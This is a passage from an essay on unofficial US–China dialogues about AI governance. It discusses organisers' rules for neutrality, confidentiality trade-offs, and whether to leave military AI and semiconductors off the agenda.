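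Edelman answers people who dismiss unofficial talks by saying that officials lack the time for "100-hour dialogues" and long studies, and need outsiders to work through the options. He says these outsiders may have better ideas than diplomats, but doesn't claim they have better access. Xiao Qian, who takes part on the Chinese side, argues that the exchanges reduce misunderstanding even when they produce no news. Both are defending their own work, though they make modest claims for it.

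### The organisers' rules for neutrality

Guest and colleagues offer rules for keeping a meeting neutral. Funding should come from sources that favour neither the United States nor China. Singapore and Switzerland are good places to meet because they have fairly good relations with both countries. People from other countries should attend too, so that the event feels less like a contest. Organisers should provide translators, move into small groups when the discussion gets stuck, and present the meeting as a joint investigation, not a negotiation.

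The guide also recommends inviting people who will "engage constructively". This improves the conversation but makes it less representative. If the organisers leave out everyone who thinks cooperation with China is foolish, they will learn little about whether Congress would accept the final agreement.

The right level of confidentiality is harder to judge because it depends on the purpose of the meeting. Guest and colleagues advise letting participants repeat what they heard but not who said it, and suggest that organisers might keep some names secret. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish much more about its discussions and its members. Both are right for the meetings they have in mind. In a private dialogue, a Chinese professor needs to be able to try out an idea that might get her into trouble, while the panel has to persuade 193 governments to believe its findings.

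Finally, organisers often avoid conflict by leaving subjects out. Guest and colleagues suggest avoiding military uses of AI, since discussing national security encourages people to think about winning. That may help a meeting about accidents, but avoiding a subject is still one of the four forms of caution. If every unofficial forum followed this advice, experts would be no more candid about military AI than the diplomats who kept it out of the Global Dialogue.

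Some unofficial forums discuss political issues. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has dealt with national security from the start. In October 2025 another group of Americans and Chinese discussed semiconductors, which several advisers want to keep off the official agenda on AI. The group agreed on recommendations to both governments in NCUSCR's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Agreeing was easier because the governments were free to ignore the recommendations.
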